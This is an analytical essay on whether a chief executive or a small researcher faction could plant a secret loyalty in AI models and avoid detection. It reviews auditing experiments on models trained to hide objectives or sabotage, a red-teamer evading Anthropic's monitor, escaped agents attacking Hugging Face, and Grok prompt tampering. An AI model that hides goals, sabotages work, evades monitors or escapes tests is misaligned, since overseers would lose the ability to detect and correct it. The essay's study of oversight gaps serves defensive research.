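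By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These figures come from a prototype index that Anthropic designed itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

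An outside check followed in November. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main finding was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers still controlled the process, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

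METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. She also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true speed-up.

For a small faction, each person's output matters more than the pace of the whole company. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may be poor judges of their own output. If the true figure were a quarter of that, two researchers could still do the work of six.

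The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment that supports the same conclusion. Nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. This was one task with a measurable score, which suits agents better than much research does, but here the agents did work that would otherwise have required several skilled colleagues.

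### Three stages compared

The table applies the secrecy formula to three stages of automation. The number of people in each cell is an assumption, and *q* is set at 10% for those who know the purpose and 3% for those who do not.

| Stage | Chief executive | Researcher faction |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Tells eight skilled employees: 43% | Needs eight members across several teams: 43% |
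| AI does part of it | Tells one technical aide and uses three helpers who do not know the purpose: 82% | Two members direct agents: 81% |
| AI does all of it | Uses three helpers who do not know the purpose: 91% | Two members: 81%, but only if they still have access |

When people do all the research, neither a chief executive nor a faction of researchers can keep the number of people involved small, because the chief executive lacks the technical skill and the faction needs members at several stages of the AI development pipeline.

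In the middle stage, agents can replace most of those members, while the researchers still have their accounts and their jobs. The researchers can also judge whether an agent has done the work properly, which the chief executive cannot do, so he still needs an aide who understands the plan. Fewer colleagues read what the agents produce. A faction would therefore probably be strongest during this stage. This is an inference from how the work is changing. Neither *AI 2027* nor Kastner's scenario examines it, and no experiment has tested it.

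But the same agents help the chief executive. In the table, his chance of keeping the secret rises as much as the faction's, so the middle stage may be the faction's best without putting it ahead of him. Automated monitors also do some of the checking that colleagues no longer do. Mint reports that at Anthropic, a monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Kastner's chief executive effectively exempts himself from such a system, which two researchers could hardly do.

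The faction would still have to wait, because the AI it can tamper with in the middle stage cannot yet take over a country. If its members lost access in the meantime, they could no longer repair what they had done.

The length of the middle stage is uncertain. In *AI 2027*, it runs from early 2026, when AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%, to about September 2027, when the staff can barely follow the research. *AI 2027* says that progress during 2027 might plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts, and at the slow end the stage would last for years.

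With full automation, the executive needs no technical accomplice and can more easily dismiss potential whistleblowers. By May 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has sidelined or fired some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might blow the whistle. So much of the work is automated that the company can easily do without them. A month later, most of the remaining staff can no longer contribute anything useful, although losing all of them would still slow research by half.

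His advantage would shrink if the AI itself might report him. A 30% chance of that would cut the figure in the table's last row from 91% to 64%, below the figure for two researchers using a model that never reports anyone.

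## What auditing experiments show about getting caught

A plot can fail even if nobody involved talks, because an audit of the model may reveal it. Since 2025, researchers have studied how often this might happen by building models with hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test appears in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the test's design. A red team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then looked for it with behavioural tests, tools for reading a model's internal workings and searches of the training data.

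*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model queries. DeepMind attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. However, the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result alone doesn't show which mattered more, and that team may also have been weaker.

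The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its objective served nobody in particular. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says this was the only one of the company's major exercises in which the red team worked extensively to make the planted trait hard to discover. Most of the company's later successes therefore involved traits that were easier to find.

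### Audits in 2026

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

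The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of transcripts until Bowman read the highest-scoring ones himself. A company that no longer had people to read transcripts could miss even saboteurs like these, which nobody had trained to hide what they were doing.

Sheshadri and colleagues did train their models not to confess. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct.

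The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training.

A skilled human team might do better than this investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. But unlike real auditors, the investigator knew that every model was hiding something.

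Anthropic's audits had caught the planted models in all its earlier exercises, although in one of these the automated version identified only seven out of ten. In the latest exercise, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, the audit missed a model designed to evade it. The company's routine monitoring detected the model's harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data behind that behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) similarly found that audits from outside the model did poorly at detecting secret loyalties, while checks on the training data did better.

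The case for giving auditors the training data is therefore fairly strong, but the case for giving them the weights is more mixed. In AuditBench, the best tools did not look inside the model, and on the hardest models the investigator did 3.8 percentage points worse with tools that did than with ordinary chat. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested audits on models with planted social biases, found that all three tools for looking inside helped uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

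A loyalty that had to last for years would face a new audit with each new model. If each audit had a 22% chance of catching it, and the audits were independent, five of them would catch it 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵). Real audits would be less independent, because a blind spot in one year's methods may still be there the next year. Even so, a faction would probably have to wait longer than an executive, which would expose it to more audits.

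Researchers who study accidental misalignment (harmful goals that nobody intended) worry that planted behaviour is a poor substitute for behaviour that arises unintentionally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviour carry over. This doubt matters less here, because a secret loyalty is also planted. A bigger problem is that the planted behaviours are simple. AuditBench's loyal model tilts its policy answers towards Russia, and none of these experiments audited a model that plans patiently on behalf of one person. Many of the models were also much smaller than those an insider would want to use.

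### Who decides what auditors receive

In these experiments, the organisers agreed what access the auditors would have. In a real audit, the company's chief executive can decide this unless a law or contract guarantees outside auditors access.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors could catch a company passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In tests on 1,500 small models that each gave a yes-or-no answer, access to the models' internals was decisive for spotting the swap, more so than extra queries or computing power. In a separate test on four large language models, some access to the internals was also crucial for detecting lies, but deeper access added little.

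Access to the weights may therefore matter most when an auditor cannot trust the people who relay the model's answers. A company's own safety team investigating a few researchers can usually query the model directly, but an outsider investigating the chief executive may have to take the company's word for which model is answering.

Goyal and colleagues also describe the terms of the only outside investigation into the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Escaped agents caused that breach, but a chief executive with something to hide could ask outside investigators to accept the same terms. A faction could not impose any such terms on the company's safety team.

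No experiment has varied the rank of the person who planted the behaviour. In all of them, the people who planted it had permission to do so and no say in the audit once it began. The executive's advantage is therefore an inference from what happens when auditors have less access. Researchers could test it more directly by giving the same model to two groups of auditors, one under terms a chief executive might impose and the other with the access of an internal safety team. Goyal and colleagues' method would suit this test because it measures how success changes with access. They say it could also extend to documentation and logs.

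### What a faction's colleagues can see

A faction's members would do much of their work on systems they share with colleagues, where they would leave code changes, training examples, jobs on the company's chips and requests to AI agents. A colleague might ask about any of these, or about an unexplained change in a test result.

Anthropic routinely screens training tasks before using them, monitors the data that training produces and uses AI to help review code changes. An executive who delegated the tampering would leave similar traces, but under his employees' names.

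Colleagues who see tampering also have to recognise it. Anthropic acknowledges that its screening did not catch every faulty training task in time. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview, the model its April report covers. When honest mistakes are this common, colleagues could easily take tampering for another one.

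Technical staff may also know where the defences are weak. An employee of METR, the independent assessor, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, and the monitor caught the best line of attack about 0% of the time. Anthropic redacted details of the system's weaknesses from the public version of its report but made them available to its technical employees more broadly. This lets honest colleagues look for problems that management has missed, but it would also let a faction learn the system's weaknesses.

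Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low. That judgement covers harm the model might cause on its own and excludes intentional misuse by people, so it offers little reassurance about chief executives or small researcher factions. The company also says it cannot definitively rule out deliberate corruption of its training data.

### Planted loyalties and accidental misalignment

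Someone looking for accidental misalignment does not know what goal the model might have, whereas a secret loyalty has a principal. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that this gives defenders a distinct and tractable place to start, and they propose a programme of technical research. Banerjee gives five reasons in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but stresses that defending against them is still not easy.

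One reason is that the list of possible principals is short. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, including the leaders of AI companies and senior officials in the United States, allied countries and adversaries such as China and Russia. The technical insiders with access to training infrastructure would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority names. Auditors could test whether a model favours each person on the list.

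A chief executive would be on the short list of 25 names, while the members of a faction would be on the list of 2,000. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of names, the short list would give auditors one false alarm for every four models they tested. The long list would give them about 20 for every model, and they could easily overlook a real loyalty among them. The test could also miss a faction if its members had built the model to serve a cause rather than a person.

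The chief executive could avoid being caught even if he is on the short list. His own staff would probably run the test, and he might be able to get them to leave his name off. He could also explain away a positive result, since a model may know who runs the company that made it. Grok 4, for example, consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Auditors would have to show that the model was serving him, not just that it knew a lot about him.

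Banerjee also expects attackers to use automated AI researchers, so defenders would only have to monitor what people write to the AI. An attacker would have to write instructions in something close to ordinary language, and make them specific enough to direct the work. A chief executive without technical skill would have to ask for nearly everything, so his messages should reveal more than a researcher's, whose requests would be narrower and closer to the researcher's normal job. But monitoring requires that somebody can read the messages. Kastner's fictional chief executive used an assistant that kept no record of their conversations, and a rule requiring tamper-proof logs would help only if it also applied to the chief executive.

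Rival companies provide a check that neither a chief executive nor a researcher faction controls. Someone who plants a loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to have planted it in the others, whereas accidental misalignment could affect every company's models at once. Banerjee suggests that a suspicious government could have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and check one another's answers. This could expose a loyalty whatever the rank of the person who planted it. However, models also disagree for reasons unrelated to hidden loyalties, and a loyalty that rarely affected a model's answers would be hard to detect this way.

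Banerjee thinks cross-checking could fail in two ways. A single actor might compromise every leading company, though a foreign intelligence service would be more likely to manage this than a chief executive or a few researchers. Or one company might get so far ahead that no rival could check its models. He thinks such a lead is more likely than not, and he doubts that antitrust law is a suitable remedy when a company wins on merit. Only the chief executive can set out to create a large lead, though it would also protect a faction of researchers.

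The method for planting a loyalty might also help defenders detect it. If they were at least as capable as the attacker and had as much computing power, they could use the method on their own model and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he thinks such a link between planting and detection is possible but not necessarily likely. A company investigating two of its researchers would almost certainly have more computing power than they did. Outsiders investigating a chief executive with exclusive access to the best models would probably have less computing power and worse models than the executive.

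Banerjee's remaining reason is that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company that discovers accidental misalignment may retrain the model and get the same problem again. If it catches a researcher planting a loyalty in the model, it can dismiss him, other companies can refuse to hire him, and prosecutors can charge him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. Banerjee hopes the prospect of being caught and punished will deter rational people from trying.

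His example is a researcher, and the argument is much weaker for a chief executive, because the board would first have to show that the executive was responsible. A model's loyalty to him would not prove that he had asked for it, since an overzealous subordinate or an enemy who wanted to discredit him could have planted it.

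## What insiders at AI companies have done

Between 2023 and 2026, the known incidents involving insiders at AI companies included altered chatbots, an alleged bugging, disputed dismissals and a failed attempt to remove a chief executive. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what happened. Nothing on the public record suggests that any of the people involved wanted to seize power, but the incidents are the best direct evidence of how insiders of different ranks behave, what access they use and how quickly anyone finds out.

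### Grok and its owner

In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show its system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. It included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

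If that is right, one person below executive level acted alone and needed only permission to edit the prompt. A line in a prompt is much cruder than a loyalty trained into a model, and much easier to find, since xAI let users read its prompts. This line became public within days. xAI did not name the employee or publish records of the change, so nobody outside the company can check whether a superior had asked for the line or hinted that he would like it.

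Three months later, in the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok's replies on X began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, even in response to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims on X. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

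xAI disclosed neither the person's name nor their rank. Some users suspected Musk because of his views, but no public evidence shows that he made or ordered the change. An employee who agreed with him could have done it, and so could one who wanted to embarrass him. What is established is that a single overnight edit changed what a widely used chatbot said about politics, and that the company's review did not prevent it.

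In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users saw from its displayed reasoning that it was searching for Musk's opinions before it answered some contentious questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company called this unintended and changed the prompt. The explanation is plausible, and nobody has produced evidence of an order, but users would have seen much the same thing if xAI's staff had wanted Grok to defer to Musk.

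### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They kept it from Altman until that day and told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only shortly before the announcement. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. So a small group near the top of an AI company kept a plan secret, though the plan was lawful and they needed to hide it only until they had voted.

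Keeping Altman out was much harder. Microsoft offered to hire him, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that more than 700 employees threatened to follow him there. He was back after four days. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Sutskever had changed sides by then and that Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats (Fortune, 2024). Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

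The Altman case shows how hard it can be to stop a chief executive even after the people with formal power over him have acted. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff or its main investor. The case is not an example of the threat itself, because nobody had accused Altman of trying to take over a country.

The same employees might not protect a chief executive whom they knew to be plotting a coup. In 2023, the board gave them only a vague reason for removing the chief executive, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Clear evidence of a crime might have turned them against him. A board that suspected a secret loyalty would probably have no such evidence at first, and its explanation might sound just as vague.

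The employees' threat to quit worked because OpenAI could not replace them. If AI systems did most of the research, a walkout would hurt the company less, and a board might find it easier to dismiss the chief executive. The board would lose that advantage if the systems were secretly loyal to him, or if only he knew how to direct them.

Researchers have had no comparable protection. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, after an internal investigation. When the board tried to remove the chief executive in November 2023, staff revolted and Microsoft offered to hire them all, but neither happened after these dismissals. OpenAI was also looking for better ways to monitor its staff, and had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers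 for Leaking Information*.

### A recorder behind the television

The most serious recent accusation against an individual insider is that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, used or tried to use a device to intercept oral communications. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The US Department of Justice announced the charge in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

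Prosecutors say that Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room and used a workplace tool to find out about meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. He allegedly also used an AI tool for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Nobody else faces charges. OpenAI said that it had used its own models to help trace the device to him, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

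Investigators believe that he planted the recorder around 28 September, about two days before it was noticed. However, prosecutors later claimed that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). If that is true, somebody had been recording for weeks before the company noticed.

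Alfozan's purpose is in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a filing in which they left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The 27 October indictment accuses him only of interception, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes, and does not mention trade-secret theft or economic espionage.

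A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the trade-secrets theory or for speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

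Alfozan is accused of spying, and nobody has suggested that he tried to alter a model. The case still shows how access differs by rank, since an engineer has to break into executives' conversations to learn what they discuss, while a chief executive attends most of their meetings and can ask for records of the rest.

In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. It accused him of moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. He began in May 2022, and Google did not catch him until December 2023. At one point a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China. The colleague may have thought he was doing a small favour, like the helpers in Kastner's scenario. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

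### Warnings and open code

Alfozan's alleged method seems laborious for someone with an engineer's login. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred people from searching it for secrets, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

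OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the model weights nor all of the critical details about its models. Both descriptions could be accurate. If so, access to the shared repository would help a researcher faction learn how other teams train, test and monitor models, which its members would otherwise have to find out by recruiting someone from each team. The restrictions OpenAI describes would still stop them from simply taking a finished model.

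The five people also described only what code employees could read, not what they could change. The report gives a little more cause for concern about changes, because three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models, and that these changes did not always get a security check. They were worried about outside attacks, but if honest employees regularly changed testing tools without a security check, a dishonest one could have done the same without raising suspicion. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

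In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from one of OpenAI's rivals to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported what they had found, and OpenAI thanked them. Break-ins like this make it harder to hold insiders responsible, because an engineer whose name is on a suspicious change can plausibly say that an intruder made it.

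Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about the danger of Chinese espionage, and sent it to some board members after an outsider broke into the company's internal message channels. According to his account, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI dismissed him the following year because of the memo, when another warning might have been enough.

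Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Some months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

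These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have fallen out with the company. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. But if the sources are right, staff had described the weakness to the people who could fix it, and those people acted only after a public disaster. In the meantime, a researcher faction or a chief executive could have exploited the weakness, and the chief executive would have known about it because his staff had told him.

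### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had worked on AI safety and had recently spoken publicly about the risks of AI. Korbak had written on X that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for its outside investigators.

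The most detailed account is in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries *Wall Street Journal* reporting. After a news site published a story in September about the design of OpenAI's newest model, the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and looked at their messages. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

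OpenAI says its investigation of the three safety researchers it fired found clear violations of policy. Its research leaders said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once. It has not published the evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

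The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI faulted how he communicated with METR, one of the outside investigators, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to safety organisations. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also say that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

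Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what either side has published. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong incentives to deny it, so employees cannot rely on the denial. They also cannot assume that the researchers know the company's whole case, because OpenAI says there was a further breach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

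The inquiry's methods are less disputed than its conclusion, and they help show how exposed each kind of insider is. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a week after it began to suspect them, and it was able to examine their private phones. If they had been a faction working on a secret loyalty, the inquiry might well have disrupted it, although the disappearing messages would have hidden some of the evidence. A board could not count on getting a chief executive's phone so easily. OpenAI's board had needed to act against Altman without warning, and he still returned within days.

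The case of the three researchers also shows how an innocent group can look like a faction. They say they were colleagues who shared worries and discussed safety with an outsider over an app that many people in Silicon Valley use. A security team that treated every such group as suspicious would catch more plotters, but it would also drive away the people most likely to report a chief executive. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If so, the dismissals, justified or not, have made it slightly less likely that anyone would report an executive who was plotting to seize power.

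### When an executive does the same thing

In July 2025 Grok told a user on X that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and wrote that he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates. Musk had made the chatbot's politics more like his own. xAI had said that an unauthorised person made roughly the same kind of change in May. Nobody called Musk's change a security incident, because he runs the company and was entitled to change its product.

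Chief executives can hardly appear in most incident records, because the records count unauthorised changes and chief executives can authorise their own. If an engineer at OpenAI had switched off the monitoring of a model test, the company could have dismissed him, but executives were making a business decision when they went ahead with tests that their staff thought nobody was monitoring properly.

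The law can also treat such decisions as the company's. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, blaming what the state's attorney general called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the claims, and even if the state wins, the judgment may not identify who made which decisions.

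Records of executives' acts are scattered across lawsuits, newspaper reports and the executives' own posts. The public knows about the fertility answer because Musk announced the fix himself. Journalists also watch executives, and users will react when a chief executive openly changes a product. Private requests, such as one for a helpful-only model or for conversations that nobody logs, go unreported because only the few employees who carry them out would know about them.

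xAI's promise after the May incident illustrates the gap. The company said it would stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. It did not say whether the rule would apply to Musk, or who would be in a position to turn him down. A fair comparison of the two ranks would need a list of every unusual change to a model and every unusual grant of access, including the authorised ones. No AI company is known to publish such a list.

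### Counting only the cases that came out

The table compares the cases in which somebody altered a model or took information, or may have done so.

| Case | Who acted | Others involved | Time before it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's instruction to ignore criticism, February 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | None, according to xAI | Days |
| Change to Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Somebody whom xAI did not identify | None disclosed | Hours |
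| Grok 4 consulting Musk's views, July 2025 | Nobody, according to xAI | None | Days |
| Theft of Google's trade secrets, from 2022 | An engineer, convicted in 2026 | A colleague who scanned his badge | About 19 months |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors; he has pleaded not guilty | Nobody else charged | Two days for the device, perhaps weeks for the recordings |

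Nobody in the second column is an executive, as far as the public knows. Misuse by researchers and engineers may be easier to discover and to classify as wrongdoing than misuse by executives, so this pattern does not establish that researchers and engineers are the greater danger. Suppose executives and staff, as groups, each misused their access 20 times, and half of the staff's acts came to light but only a tenth of the executives'. The record would contain ten cases against staff and two against executives.

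Insiders' actions were discovered fastest when the public could see the results. Some of Grok's millions of users noticed its strange answers at once. Ding copied files quietly, and his employer took more than a year and a half to catch him. A secret loyalty would be closer to Ding's case, since its designers would want nobody to notice any difference in the model, so the quick discovery of the changes to Grok is not very reassuring.

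The lack of any known attempt to seize power is weak evidence too. Five leading companies over four years make 20 company-years. If each company had a 14% chance of an attempt each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no attempts in that time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore gives good reason to reject only rates above about 14% a year, assuming every attempt comes to light. If only half did, that threshold would rise to about 28%. Few people think the true rate is anywhere near that high. For most of those years, the models also could not have helped anybody take over a country, so even a very ambitious insider had little reason to try.

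None of these cases involves a group of researchers who secretly worked together to change a model. A plot is more likely to leak when more people know about it, so factions should make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases. Their absence is a modest reason to think they have been rare so far. The same reasoning provides little reassurance about chief executives, who could have acted through one assistant, or through employees who thought they were following ordinary instructions.

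## What each might want: documents and research on motive

The known incidents reveal little about what insiders want. The best documents on the motives of people who run AI companies come from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused them of abandoning their non-profit mission. The case made public emails, parts of a private journal and weeks of testimony about who should control the company. No comparable record exists for researchers, so the evidence about them comes mostly from studies of insiders in other fields.

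### The founders' argument over control

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders began to negotiate over a for-profit company because they had decided that a non-profit could not raise enough money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at any intellectual task. According to OpenAI (2024), which published many of the founders' emails during Musk's lawsuit against it, Musk demanded most of the shares, control of the company and the post of chief executive.

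On 20 September Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had said he did not want that, but the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he had said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They therefore saw little sense in setting up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

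Musk argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Their reply anticipates the worry that automation will make employees' refusal matter less.

The same email questioned Altman's motives, in a passage that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after Sutskever sent the email. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

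This is good evidence that two close colleagues worried about both men's motives years before anyone went to court, but much weaker evidence of what those motives were. The founders were arguing about shares and board seats in a small company, and nobody proposed to take over a country. Even so, Sutskever and Brockman's advice did not depend on knowing Musk's motives, because they wanted a structure that would be safe even if his intentions changed.

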